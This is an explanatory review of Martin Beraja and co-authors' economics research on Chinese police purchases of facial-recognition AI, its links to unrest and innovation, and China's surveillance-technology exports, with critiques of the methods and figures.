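# Martin Beraja on "AI-tocracy": facial recognition, autocracy and surveillance exports

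## Martin Beraja and the study of police data in Chinese AI firms

Martin Beraja is an economist at the Haas School of Business of the University of California, Berkeley. He studies how governments use artificial intelligence (AI) and what they could do about it. Much of his evidence comes from work on China with David Yang of Harvard, Noam Yuchtman of Oxford and, in two papers, Andrew Kao. They study facial-recognition AI, software that identifies or tracks people by matching faces in images or video. They argue that Chinese police demand for this software has helped the regime keep control and Chinese firms innovate, a combination they named "AI-tocracy". They also find that China sells the technology disproportionately to autocracies and weak democracies.

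Beraja received his PhD from the University of Chicago in 2016, spent a year at Princeton, joined MIT in 2017 and moved to Berkeley in 2025. His early research was on business cycles. *Research Statement* (Beraja 2023) describes papers on why the Great Recession hit some US states much harder than others, and on how Argentine firms set prices in years when monthly inflation ranged from almost 200% to below zero. In the regional papers, he warned that conclusions about the United States cannot be drawn directly from differences between California and Texas, because some forces work differently at the national level. The police-data study, which first appeared as a draft in 2020, also compares places, but uses Chinese prefectures (the administrative level below the province) instead of US states.

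In a 2023 lecture at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US research organization, Beraja explained how his AI papers fit together. *Artificial Intelligence and Governments* sorts them under "the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly". The Good is the possibility that governments might speed up innovation by giving AI firms access to the large amounts of data they hold. The Bad is automation, and Beraja and Nathan Zorzi have worked out when a government would have reason to slow it down. The Ugly is surveillance, which covers the studies of unrest in China and of exports. These categories overlap, since police video is the raw material of both the Good and the Ugly.

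His newer work has moved away from China. In *Generalized Disruption* (2025), Beraja and Yuchtman discuss who owns the inputs that AI systems need, such as online content. In *The Life-cycle of Concentrated Industries* (2026), Beraja and Buera ask when a government should step in as digital and AI markets concentrate. In *The Value of Organizational Learning Technologies* (2026), Beraja and Eduard Talamàs estimate that tools that speed up learning inside firms could double US output.

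### The Chinese records

Chinese police forces buy facial recognition from private firms, and the purchases leave public records. Two of the studies start from the procurement database of China's Ministry of Finance, which yielded 2,997,105 contracts from all levels of government between 2013 and 2019. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) ask whether working with police data helps a firm make commercial products. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) connect police purchases to political unrest.

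To find the relevant contracts, Beraja and his co-authors compiled a list of 7,837 Chinese firms that make facial-recognition AI, mostly from Tianyancha, a database of company registrations. The list includes specialists such as Yitu, camera makers such as Hikvision and the AI units of conglomerates such as Baidu. They matched 28,023 contracts to 1,095 of these firms. In both papers, a public security contract is a purchase from one of these firms by the police or another domestic security body. The category includes purchases by border control, "stability maintenance" offices and the "smart city" units of local government.

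Sources differ on the number of public security contracts. *AI-tocracy* counts 28,023, but the earlier paper gives that figure for all contracts with facial-recognition firms, and Beraja said 10,677 in his lecture. The main estimates in the police-data study depend on a smaller group in any case, because they follow each firm from its first contract. For 919 firms, that first contract came from a public security agency.

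Both papers use the same contract as an example. On August 29, 2018, a municipal police department in Heilongjiang, a province in the northeast, hired an AI firm to enlarge the department's system for collecting identity information. According to *AI-tocracy*, the system had to cover at least 30 million individuals. The earlier paper describes the system as able to store and analyze at least 30 million facial images, and treats that as a substantial amount of data to which the firm gains access. But the contract specifies the system's required capacity, and a firm can build a system that large without permission to train its own products on the data.

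Beraja and his coauthors measure innovation by counting the software that firms register. Chinese firms must register new releases and major upgrades with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and the researchers collected every registration by the firms on their list. They could test the coverage on one company, Megvii, and found that the register contained all 103 releases named in the prospectus for its stock-market listing.

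The register does not record who a product is for, so Beraja and colleagues trained a text classifier to infer this from the product's description. They labeled 13,000 products by hand and used 90% of them to train a recurrent neural network, a type of model that reads text in sequence. The network sorts products by customer into government (such as "smart city" traffic monitoring), commercial (such as visual recognition for shops) or general, where the description names no clear user. In these studies, "commercial software" means software the classifier put in the commercial group. On the remaining 10% of labeled products, they report median accuracy of 98% for a product's function but only 72% for its customer, which is still much better than guessing among three groups. They also report that the classifier is very accurate on government software and conservative in labeling software commercial.

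### Three ways of getting at cause

Firms that win police contracts may have been better to begin with, so comparing them with firms that lose proves little. An event study addresses part of this problem by lining firms up by the date of an event, here the first contract, and comparing each firm's output in every half-year before and after. If future winners' output was already growing faster, that should be visible in the periods before the contract.

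A contract brings a firm money and contacts as well as data, and an event study cannot separate their effects. Beraja and his coauthors therefore use triple differences to compare the change after a public security contract that offers a lot of data with the change after one that offers little. This removes any effect that all police contracts have in common.

An instrument is a source of variation that shifts the suspected cause and is assumed to affect the outcome in no other way. The *AI-tocracy* paper uses weather as an instrument because weather changes the chance of a protest. The police-data study has no instrument and depends on the assumption that, among firms with a police contract and after statistical controls, the amount of data is not correlated with anything else that drives software output.

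### Why police video might help a shop

An engineer who spends a month on a police system cannot spend that month on a product for retailers. Data are different, since a firm can use the same video, or the algorithm it trained on that video, for both customers. An algorithm that follows a suspect from one camera to the next can follow a shopper from one aisle to the next. Beraja and colleagues put this into a small model of a firm's commercial output:

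q_c = F_c(d_g, d_p, s, n_c; X, C)

Here d_g is government data, d_p private data, s other inputs that the firm can share across uses (such as software for managing large datasets), and n_c inputs it cannot share, such as staff. X stands for the character of the firm and C for everything about the contract other than data. The effect of more government data then has four parts:

Δq_c/Δd_g = ∂F_c/∂d_g + (∂F_c/∂d_p)(Δd_p/Δd_g) + (∂F_c/∂s)(Δs/Δd_g) + (∂F_c/∂n_c)(Δn_c/Δd_g)

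The term ∂F_c/∂d_g is the direct gain from data that serve two purposes. The private-data term lowers the total if the firm uses police video in place of data it would have gathered itself. The term in s raises the total if the firm learns how to handle data in general by working with a huge archive. The term in n_c lowers it if the firm moves engineers from commercial projects to police work. In theory the sum could be positive or negative, and Beraja and his coauthors set out to estimate it.

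They cannot see how much data any firm received, so they use cameras as a stand-in. From 5,837 prefectural contracts for surveillance cameras they added up the high-resolution cameras that each prefecture had bought by a given date and divided by its population. A data-rich contract is one with a public security agency in a prefecture above the median on this measure when it awarded the contract. The rest are data-scarce. Of the 919 firms, 387 began with a data-rich contract and 532 with a data-scarce one. The equation they estimate is

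y_it = Σ_T β1_T·T_it·Data_i + Σ_T β2_T·T_it + α_t + γ_i + ε_it

where y_it is the cumulative number of products that firm i has released by half-year t, T_it marks the time before or since its first contract, and Data_i equals one if that contract was data-rich. The terms α_t and γ_i absorb whatever affects all firms at one moment and whatever is constant about one firm, and ε_it is the error. The β2 coefficients trace what follows a data-scarce contract, and the β1 coefficients give the extra that comes with a data-rich one. Beraja and colleagues report these estimates, in numbers of products:

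| Time since first contract | Commercial, after a data-scarce contract | Commercial, extra if data-rich | Government, after a data-scarce contract | Government, extra if data-rich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 years | 4.0 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 years | 5.8 | 1.9 | 5.6 | 2.9 |

After three years, firms with a data-rich contract had released about 1.9 more commercial products than they would have with a data-scarce one, a rise of 20.2% on the level before the contract. For government software the difference was 2.9 products, which the paper reports as 51.9%, though it is nearer 37% of the average of 7.8 government products that these firms had made before their first contract. The paper's central result is that police work did not, on balance, crowd out commercial work.

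The standard error on the commercial estimate is 0.55, so the data are compatible with an effect of anywhere from just under one extra product to almost three. Commercial output also rose by nearly six products after a data-scarce contract, which offered little video, so about three quarters of the rise after a data-rich contract would have occurred without the additional cameras.

### Rival explanations

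The estimates hold when the authors control for the contract's value, local GDP per person and how far the contract's wording departs from that of contracts outside public security. These controls matter because prefectures with many cameras might also pay more, offer a richer local market or set different tasks. Leaving out Beijing and Shanghai, or a firm's home province, where political connections could matter most, also changes little. A data-rich contract might also attract investors and customers as a sign of quality. That sign should add less for subsidiaries whose parent company had already won a government contract through another subsidiary, but the authors still find the effect when they look only at this group.

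The possibility that better firms won the data-rich contracts is harder to rule out. Firms whose first contracts were data-rich were older, founded on average in 2007 or 2008 rather than 2010. They had more capital, $35.3 million against $19.9 million, and had already released more products, 27 against 21. Firm fixed effects (the γ_i above) remove differences that stay constant, but a good firm may also grow faster. The authors answer that the two groups show no difference in output before the contract, though it would be more exact to say no statistically significant difference. Two years before the contract, the estimated gap in commercial software is 0.6 products, and its margin of error extends to about 1.7, nearly the size of the effect they find three years after the contract. It is more reassuring that the estimates barely change with a control that lets firms follow different paths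 according to their age, capital, earlier funding and earlier software.

Another of their checks is weaker than it looks. They compare police contracts with contracts from bodies such as banks and schools, which hold less video, and again find that firms produce more commercial software after the police contracts. They argue that this should settle worries about selection, because selection often ran in the opposite direction when they compared high- and low-surveillance prefectures. A footnote gives the example that firms in high-surveillance prefectures had less capital than firms in low-surveillance ones, $13 million against $61 million. The paper's own summary table shows the reverse, with the $35.3 million and $19.9 million given above. If the table is right, stronger firms went to the data-richer side in both comparisons, and the check cannot settle the worries about selection.

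Matilde Bombardini (2021), in *Data-Intensive Innovation and the State*, a conference discussion of an earlier draft, praised the paper and could think of only one alternative explanation it had not addressed, which was that police forces that rely heavily on cameras may pick firms with better prospects. The published paper controls for what a firm had done by the time of its contract, but a police force might know more than that. The paper concedes that it cannot control directly for unobserved differences that change over time. It also reports that more firms bid for data-rich contracts, and at lower prices, which is consistent with firms wanting the data. However, more bidders also give those police forces more firms to choose from, which Bombardini's explanation requires.

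Bombardini was also puzzled by the camera measure. If Harbin, with 10.6 million people, had 100,000 cameras and Daqing, with 2.9 million, had 50,000, cameras per person would make Daqing the data-rich city, although Harbin would surely record more faces. She would have multiplied cameras by population instead of dividing. The authors divide because a dense network captures the same face many times, from many angles, which is what training requires. They also show that a plain count of cameras gives similar results, which considerably weakens the objection.

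Her other doubt concerned the similarity of the two effects. In the draft, commercial and government software output rose by almost the same amount at the same time. In the published estimates, the additional increase from a data-rich contract differs between the two kinds of software by the third year, but the increase after a data-scarce contract is still nearly identical, at 5.8 and 5.6 products. This could mean that firms immediately apply everything they learn from police work to commercial products. But the classifier may also have labelled some government products as commercial, which would make the two increases look more alike. Beraja and his co-authors repeated the analysis using only products that the classifier had assigned with more confidence, and the result held, so misclassification probably does not explain all of it.

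The remaining explanation is learning by doing, which the authors treat as part of the effect of data rather than an alternative to it. Firms with data-rich contracts did go on to release more software for storing, transmitting and managing data, so some learning took place. To test whether learning explains the whole effect, the authors control for how much of this software a firm had made before its contract, as a proxy for how much it stood to learn. The estimate for commercial software hardly changes, and they conclude that the data and the algorithms also matter directly. That conclusion is less secure than the estimate because the control measures a firm's potential to learn, not how much it learned.

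None of the paper's tests shows a firm training a commercial product on police video. Bombardini asked whether the Chinese government restricts what firms may do with the data. Beraja and his coauthors acknowledge that there may be technical or legal limits, but say a firm could still reuse the trained algorithm. Bombardini also proposed testing whether firms that already had plenty of data gained less, as they should if data explain the gains. The closest test in the published paper splits firms by age, capital, funding and past software, and the gains were similar in both halves. If older and richer firms have more data of their own, this result is somewhat at odds with the paper's explanation. The comparison of contracts does establish that something about contracts in camera-dense prefectures is associated with more commercial software, and data are the best candidate so far.

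### Innovation, privacy and state money

If Beraja and his colleagues are right, a government that gives data to its contractors is running an innovation policy, even if unintentionally. They suggest that the same could hold for health records and satellite images. In Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage* (2022), Yang said that debate in the West attends only to the value of privacy and overlooks the burden privacy rules place on industries that depend on data. He declined to say whether the rules are justified. Bombardini called the loss of freedom and privacy the elephant in the room, and Beraja and his co-authors agree that a verdict would require measuring that loss, which will differ between societies. Beraja and Yuchtman note that in 2019 San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition. Beraja wrote in 2023 that he and his co-authors were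 studying in a separate paper whether providing public data is justified when citizens care about privacy.

So far, only one side of the trade-off has been measured, and only by counting software releases, which reveal little about the products' value. Generalizing from these firms to whole countries is even harder. The study compares Chinese firms with one another, so it cannot show how they would have fared under a democracy or stricter privacy law, and Beraja's warning about California and Texas applies. A firm that gains from police data may take business from a firm without it. Beraja and his coauthors note that giving data to selected firms could discourage others from entering the market.

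The Chinese state also supports AI firms with capital. In *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024) traced 1,863 government venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young companies, and found that they had invested $912 billion in the decade to mid-2023. Between 2000 and 2023, the funds put $184 billion into 9,623 AI firms, a category that extends far beyond facial recognition because the researchers identified firms by keywords such as "big data" and "automation". Government funds were more evenly spread across the country than private ones and chose firms that had produced less software. The average privately backed firm had produced three times as much by the time it received investment. Output at government-backed firms then grew by around 500%, faster than at privately backed firms, though from a much lower base and to a lower total. Among firms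 that raised both kinds of funding, the government invested first in about 71% of cases, and the researchers think private investors treated its choice as a signal. They do not claim that the returns justify the spending, and they warn that giving officials so much discretion risks corruption. The police-data study adjusts for the funding a firm had raised before its first contract but not for later state investment. If local governments with many cameras also bought shares in their contractors, that investment may explain some of the growth attributed to data.

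## AI-tocracy: unrest, police purchases of facial recognition, and innovation

The police-data study left open whether the contracts help the government that awards them. In a 2021 draft of *AI-tocracy*, Beraja and colleagues set two conditions for what they called a "symbiosis" between autocrats and innovators. New technology must raise an autocrat's chance of staying in power, and the autocrat's spending on it must lead to further innovation. They test both conditions on Chinese facial recognition in the version published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2023. They link the same 7,837 firms' contracts and software records to 9,267 episodes of local unrest between 2014 and 2020. They ask whether police buy more AI after unrest, whether the AI then reduces unrest, and whether the firms that supply it go on to make more software.

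### Unrest and police purchases

The unrest data come from GDELT (the Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone), which uses software to extract events from news reports around the world. More than 100 of its sources covered China in these years. "AI-tocracy" counts three of GDELT's twenty types of event, which are protests, demands (for aid or a change of leadership, for example) and threats (such as to boycott). Only about a quarter of these events are protests. The averages in the paper's summary table imply nearly 20,000 events, about twice the number given in its text.

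To relate unrest to purchases, the authors estimate

AI_i,t+1 = β·Unrest_it + α_t + γ_i + δ_t·X_i + ε_it

where AI_i,t+1 is the number of public security contracts that prefecture i awards to facial-recognition firms in the quarter after t. The terms α_t and γ_i are fixed effects as before, here for quarters and prefectures, and X_i stands for local conditions such as income, population and tax revenue. The authors measure both unrest and purchases in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely a quantity varies. They find that one SD more unrest is followed by about 0.20 SD more procurement.

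An increase of one standard deviation, or 18 events, in a quarter leads to about 0.7 additional contracts in the next. This is a large outbreak of unrest, since the average prefecture has 2.4 events and 1.7 contracts a quarter. Purchases are only slightly higher before the unrest, peak in the quarter after it and then decline, which suggests that police were reacting to events. Police also buy more high-resolution cameras after unrest.

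Press censorship can distort counts of unrest based on Chinese news reports. Beraja and his co-authors cite earlier research finding that Chinese censors do not generally target local unrest, and they report similar counts from other sources, such as Radio Free Asia. They also get similar results for protests, demands and threats separately, although censors should care more about some of these than others. The γ_i term removes constant differences in censorship between prefectures. It would be a bigger problem, especially for the claim that AI reduces unrest, if police forces that buy AI also get better at keeping protests out of the news.

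A local slump or scandal could cause both protests and police spending, so "AI-tocracy" uses weather as an instrument for unrest. It starts with 18 daily measurements, including rain, thunder and visibility, from 260 weather stations. It combines these with one another and with an indicator for whether unrest occurred anywhere else in China that day, because weather makes no difference when nobody is planning to protest. LASSO, a regression method that discards weak predictors, then picks the combinations that best predict local unrest. When only this predicted part of unrest is used, the effect on purchases is 0.38 SD, nearly twice as large as before.

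That figure depends partly on chance, because the procedure splits the data at random and the published estimate comes from one split. Across the first 100 random seeds, the median estimate is 0.241, much closer to the 0.20 estimated without the instrument. The effect remains positive and significant with several other estimation methods, so the evidence that it exists is stronger than the evidence for its size.

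Weather could also affect police purchases in other ways, for instance by reducing local incomes and tax revenue, but controlling for both barely changes the estimate. "AI-tocracy" also reports that weather alone, without the indicator for unrest elsewhere, does not predict purchases, which is good evidence against a direct effect of storms. But it reports that weather alone does not strongly predict local unrest either, so the instrument gets much of its strength from unrest in the rest of China. If police in thundery prefectures react to unrest elsewhere differently from police in dry ones, the estimate will include that difference as if it were an effect of local unrest. Controlling for income and revenue reduces this risk but cannot remove it.

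### Police AI and later unrest

Police buy AI where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make the technology look like a cause of unrest. The authors ask instead whether unrest-prone weather leads to less unrest where police have already accumulated more AI:

Unrest_it = β1·AIstock_i,t−1 + β2·Weather_it + β3·(Weather_it × AIstock_i,t−1) + α_t + γ_i + δ_t·X_i + ε_it

AIstock is the police AI that a prefecture had bought by the previous quarter, and Weather is the unrest that the weather model predicts, so it too depends on unrest elsewhere. Both are in SDs from their average. The authors estimate β2 at 0.918 and β3 at −0.227. In a prefecture with an average stock of police AI, weather one SD more favorable to unrest therefore raises unrest by 0.92 SD, or about 17 events. With one SD more police AI, the increase is

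0.918 − 0.227 = 0.691 SD,

or about 13 events. The additional AI cuts the effect of the weather by a quarter.

The standard error on β3 is 0.115, so the baseline estimate is significant only at the 10% level. The data are compatible with almost no reduction and with a reduction of nearly half. Estimates that control for population are slightly larger and are significant at the 5% level. The result is stronger for police AI and cameras together. A one-SD increase in the combined stock reduces the effect of the weather from 0.91 to 0.34. "AI-tocracy" describes this as a cut of half, but it is more than 60%. Cameras alone make no clear difference, which is expected if the police need software to make use of the video.

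Even if the weather is as good as random, the stock of police AI is not, and prefectures that bought a lot of it may simply have had more capable governments. As a placebo test, "AI-tocracy" repeats the analysis with AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools. The estimate is −0.044 and not statistically significant. This is reassuring, but its margin of error overlaps with that of the police estimate, so the difference between the two is less clear than it looks. Past unrest and the career incentives of local leaders do not have a similar dampening effect either, and controlling for police hiring changes little. None of these tests would reveal whether a prefecture that responded to protests with police AI also recruited informants or tightened censorship at the same time.

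The estimate also applies more to surges of unrest than to its overall level. In average weather, one SD more police AI lowers unrest by only 0.008 SD, less than one event a year. In weather that discourages protest, the equation predicts more unrest where police have more AI, although the authors note that this increase is not statistically significant. Their evidence that AI suppresses unrest therefore comes from quarters when conditions favored protest.

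A year after buying AI, police departments also hire fewer officers, and more of their new recruits work at desks instead of on patrol. These data are consistent with the argument in *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) that AI greatly reduces the cost and labor of mass surveillance.

### Contracts and new software

To see whether political control also stimulates innovation, Beraja and his co-authors follow firms from their first "politically motivated" contract, meaning a public security contract that a prefecture awards after a quarter of above-median unrest. They acknowledge that they infer the motive rather than observe it. The label must also cover many contracts that police would have awarded anyway, since even 18 additional unrest events lead to less than one additional contract.

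Within two years of such a contract, firms had released about 10 more software products, an increase of 48.6%. About five of these were commercial. The firms had not been growing unusually fast before the contract, but they may have gained from political connections or from passing a stricter selection. The authors therefore also compare them with firms whose first contract came from a non-police body, such as a public bank or hospital, in a prefecture with similarly high unrest. The table gives the additional products after two years, with standard errors in parentheses:

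| Comparison | All software | Government | Commercial |
|---|---|---|---|
| With firms that had no contract | 10.7 (3.7) | 3.5 (1.5) | 5.1 (2.4) |
| With firms that had a non-police contract | 9.8 (3.4) | 2.2 (1.3) | 5.5 (2.2) |
| With non-police contracts, adjusting for firm size and contract value | 4.0 (3.8) | −0.1 (1.5) | 2.0 (1.6) |
| With the same adjustment, and unrest predicted from weather | 4.1 (1.7) | 1.5 (0.9) | 1.6 (0.6) |

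Adjusting for firm size and contract value cuts the advantage of police contracts by more than half, and it is no longer statistically significant. Beraja and his coauthors object that this adjustment removes too much, because money is one way a contract supports innovation. That is reasonable if the question is whether police spending helps firms. But if money explains much of the gain, a large enough contract from a bank might do nearly as well, and police data explains less of it. The advantage is significant again when they use the weather model to define high unrest, but it is then under two commercial products. Two products is therefore a better guess than five for firms of similar size with contracts of similar value.

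Unrest itself may not matter much to the firms. "AI-tocracy" compares police contracts that followed high unrest with those that followed low unrest, and finds that firms' commercial output rises at least as much after the high-unrest contracts. So political demands do not seem to crowd out commercial work, but firms also benefit from police contracts in quieter places.

"AI-tocracy" measures what it calls "frontier innovation" by counting software products, which is an imperfect measure. The paper concedes in a footnote that most of the products are small inventions that do not shift the frontier much. The results hold when the count includes only new products and major upgrades, or only software that recognizes faces in video, which is harder than matching still images. The paper also notes that Chinese firms held the top four places in a US government test of facial-recognition accuracy,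 though this does not show that police contracts were the reason.

Exports are another test of the technology's quality. "AI-tocracy" identifies 176 export deals by the firms on its list. Firms with a politically motivated contract were 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points more likely to begin exporting than firms with a non-police contract from a similar prefecture. This effect is surprisingly large, since only 1% of the firms with a politically motivated contract exported between 2014 and 2021. That is probably because the regression weights firms by their number of subsidiaries, in which case the result mostly describes large corporate groups. Exports can also reflect price or diplomacy, so they are only indirect evidence that the technology was advanced.

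If contracted firms grow by taking customers or engineers from others, the industry as a whole may not gain. "AI-tocracy" tests for such losses among firms that never won a contract and finds none. Output barely changed at firms that shared a home prefecture with a contracted firm. Firms with a contracted sister company released 1.4 more commercial products, though not more software in total. Firms based in prefectures that experienced unrest released 24 more products within two years, more than twice the gain of the contracted firms. That is implausibly large for a spillover and probably reflects how common unrest is where technology firms are growing quickly. The tests would also miss a loss spread evenly over the whole industry, because the controls for each quarter absorb it. The authors call the tests inconclusive and say in a footnote that they cannot tell whether facial recognition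 drew resources away from other kinds of AI or from other industries.

### How strong is the cycle?

AI and autocracy can keep strengthening each other only if the new software also makes police control more effective. Firms did release more surveillance software for governments after receiving politically motivated contracts, but "AI-tocracy" measures police AI by the contracts a prefecture has signed, not by the quality of the software. The paper therefore provides separate evidence that AI dampens unrest and that contracts increase software output, but does not estimate how much one full cycle adds to either. It also measures local unrest rather than the regime's chance of staying in power, which was the condition in the 2021 draft.

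"AI-tocracy" argues that AI supplies one part of the Chinese state's coercive capacity and that repression contributes to innovation. It does not attribute China's stability primarily to AI "(yet)", or its AI innovation primarily to repression. It also acknowledges that other features of autocracy, such as the risk that the state will seize a successful firm, could offset the cycle. The paper points to similar forces in Soviet aerospace and imperial Germany's chemical industry, and notes that democracies support innovation in this way too, as the US does through its military research agency DARPA.

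*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, applies the 48.6% figure to firms with government surveillance contracts in general and presents it as part of a self-reinforcing loop. But the figure applies only to first contracts after high unrest, and to the number of products. In their 2025 chapter, Beraja and Yuchtman write that police purchases make unrest less likely, but omit the qualification about weather. They add that how a state with more AI affects people's welfare will depend on the aims of those who control it.

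### Does repression spoil the data?

Beraja and his co-authors have put their data in a public archive. The critics below address the wider thesis that AI strengthens autocracies and do not reanalyze the data.

Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University (not David Yang, who co-wrote *AI-tocracy*), poses the most direct challenge. His paper *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* argues that repression deprives AI of the information it needs. People who fear punishment avoid saying what they think, so a model trained on their posts has few examples of real dissent to learn from. Using an experiment and Chinese censorship data, he finds that AI censors less accurately as repression increases, especially during political crises, and that more data does not easily fix the problem. Data from freer countries do help, but Yang and Roberts (2023), in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*,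 warn that data flow in both directions, so censorship and propaganda can also shape AI built in democracies.

This is a new version of an old problem. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023), a blog post about Yang's work, points out that rulers who silence dissent also lose track of public opinion. Some run secret polls for this reason.

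Yang's evidence is about text and may not apply to faces. People who censor themselves online still have the same face, and a camera system can learn to match faces without any examples of dissent. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, an interview with the political scientists Molly Roberts and Jennifer Pan, Truex suggested that China may have too few dissidents to train a system that spots potential troublemakers. That would make it harder to predict who will protest, but not to identify people who already have.

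Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, draw the same distinction. They accept that AI can confirm the identity of someone the state already suspects, but doubt that it can pick out future opponents from a whole population. If ten people in a million are real threats and a system is 99% accurate, it will catch nearly all ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one alarm in a thousand will be correct. Police can ignore the alarms, which makes the system useless, or follow them up and anger thousands of people. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real opponents. Better software helps, but Anastasopoulos and Lian argue it cannot remove this trade-off while dissent is rare, people adapt and local officials manipulate the figures they send to Beijing.

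Anastasopoulos and Lian point to the pandemic health codes, which assigned people a color that determined where they could go. In 2022 officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them from traveling to a protest. That November, protests against the lockdowns spread across the country, and the government soon lifted most of its restrictions. These events came after the period that *AI-tocracy* covers. Because its controls for each quarter remove whatever raises unrest everywhere at once, the paper also provides little evidence on how well police AI works against a nationwide movement. But Anastasopoulos and Lian report that the authorities later detained or pressured some of the protesters, and tracking down known participants is one of the uses of facial recognition that Beraja and his co-authors had in mind.

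### Language models

The thesis extends to language models only if political control gives their makers something they can use elsewhere, as police video may have done for facial-recognition firms. But the makers of Chinese chatbots mainly face restrictions. *Position* (2026) cites rules from August 2023 that require AI-generated content to align with "socialist core values" and ban content that threatens national unity or government authority.

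There is some evidence of a market for AI censorship tools like the one for police cameras. *The party's AI* (2025), an Australian Strategic Policy Institute report based partly on procurement documents, finds that the Chinese Communist Party has created market mechanisms that encourage private firms to develop these tools. This matches the demand side of *AI-tocracy*, but the report does not establish whether such firms then make better products for other customers, as the facial-recognition firms seem to have done.

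Weber (2025), in *Why DeepSeek Is So Dangerous*, expects cheap language models to help the party stay in power longer. He foresees AI agents that phone activists after a protest or cancel the travel plans of people under police restrictions, and he notes that the computer maker Lenovo already runs a system in Barcelona that lets police search and summarize large amounts of video. But he worries that officers will approve whatever the software proposes without checking it. His forecast concerns the analysis of video and other records, where self-censorship should be less of a problem than in Yang's study of posts.

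Roberts and Pan told Truex that Chinese models perform very well on most non-political tasks, so censorship does not seem to have held them back much there. But political and non-political tasks are not always easy to separate. Pan was using the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek to plan a family visit to the Great Wall when it reached a mention of Mao Zedong and deleted the whole conversation, including the ticket prices and opening times. She said that nobody knows how often this happens or how it will affect the many applications that other companies are building on Chinese models.

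## China's exports of surveillance AI to autocracies

If police demand in China helped firms there build good facial recognition, other governments can buy it. *Exporting Autocracy via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, March 2022) proposed that this demand would make Chinese firms more competitive abroad and that their exports would have a political bias. The team first reported results in 2023 and revised them in April 2025. The revised draft, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, covers deals from 2008 to 2021. Kao lists it on his website as a working paper that the *American Economic Review* has invited the team to resubmit.

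Beraja and his coauthors conclude that China has an advantage in exporting surveillance AI, that it exports disproportionately to autocracies and weak democracies, and that these countries buy more of it in years of unrest. "Surveillance AI" means facial recognition and related systems, including "smart city" systems for monitoring urban areas.

### Finding the deals

Customs statistics have no code for AI, so the authors built their own record of the trade. They began with about 1,300 sources that Feldstein (2019), in *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*, had gathered for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank. Software extracted the company, the two countries and the year from each source. A research assistant then checked whether each source described a real deal and found that only 313 did.

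The authors then searched the websites and press coverage of every firm in Feldstein's report, which brought the total to 1,377 deals. To depend less on his choice of firms, they repeated the search for 2,878 surveillance AI companies in Capital IQ, a financial database. The final count is 1,636 deals, from 36 exporting countries to 136 importing ones. To test the software, they read all 206 sources on Google that it had rejected and found two errors.

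The category is broad and includes both a Huawei "Safe City" project in Laos and a German security system for the bridge between Hong Kong and Macao. The database also includes sales to private companies, because the authors think many are subcontractors or intermediaries for governments.

For comparison, the authors use ten "frontier technologies" named by the OECD, such as robotics, drones and genomics, and match them to 16 product codes in United Nations trade data. These codes are broad too, and include steam turbines and radioactive materials. Customs records are also much more complete than press releases. The authors therefore compare whether two countries trade in a technology at all, rather than how much. Using amounts gives similar results.

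### China's lead

Among the 100 largest economies, China has 238 deals with 83 countries, and the US has 211 deals with 57. China's lead is larger in countries than in deals. Whether it also leads in value is unknown, because the authors could find a price for only about 5% of deals. In those, the median was $22.5 million for Chinese deals and $21.5 million for others.

A large exporter will sell many things to many countries, so the authors ask whether China stands out more in surveillance AI than in other technologies:

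trade_ijs = β0 + β1·China_i + β2·AI_s + β3·(China_i × AI_s) + X_ij + u_ijs

Here trade_ijs equals one if country i exports technology s to country j, and X_ij stands for influences such as distance and the size of both economies. The estimate of β2 is −0.356, so exporters other than China are about 36 percentage points less likely to export surveillance AI to a given country than another frontier technology. The estimate of β3 is 0.474, so this difference shifts by about 47 points in favor of AI when the exporter is China.

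China is about 12 points more likely to export surveillance AI than other frontier technologies (−0.356 + 0.474). The draft puts this difference at 47 points, which misreads β3. In a separate regression on Chinese exports alone, AI links are 60 points less likely than other links when the customer is a strong democracy. The sample is also unclear, because the text limits it to 100 economies but the 402,300 observations match every pairing of 150 countries in 18 product categories.

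China's rank is more certain than the size of its advantage. Its coefficient is the largest of any exporter's, more than ten points above that of the second-ranked US. But the coefficient varies with the data used, from 0.383 with only smart-city deals to 0.444 with only the deals from Feldstein's sources and 0.494 without US exports.

### Which governments buy from China

Beraja and his co-authors divide importers by their score on the Polity scale of political regimes, and count those below 7 as autocracies and weak democracies. The averages for the 100 largest economies are:

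| Deals per importing country | Strong democracies | Autocracies and weak democracies |
|---|---|---|
| From all exporters | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the US | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Autocracies and weak democracies buy less surveillance AI overall, but more of it from China. The draft describes them as "more likely" to import it, meaning relative to other technologies. Allowing for the size of their economies, they are 3.8 percentage points less likely than strong democracies to import other frontier technologies from a given country, but only about half a point less likely to import surveillance AI.

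The lean toward autocracies and weak democracies is larger for Chinese exports alone. China sells other frontier technologies about equally often to these countries and to mature democracies, but its links in surveillance AI are 22 percentage points more likely with autocracies and weak democracies (coefficient 0.222, standard error 0.103, 95% confidence interval 2 to 42 points). The equivalent US coefficient is −0.015, which is close to zero, and the difference between the two countries is statistically significant. In their 2024 commentary *China's exports of facial-recognition technologies are eroding democratic institutions*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman write that about three quarters of US deals are with mature democracies, while China's are split roughly equally between the two groups.

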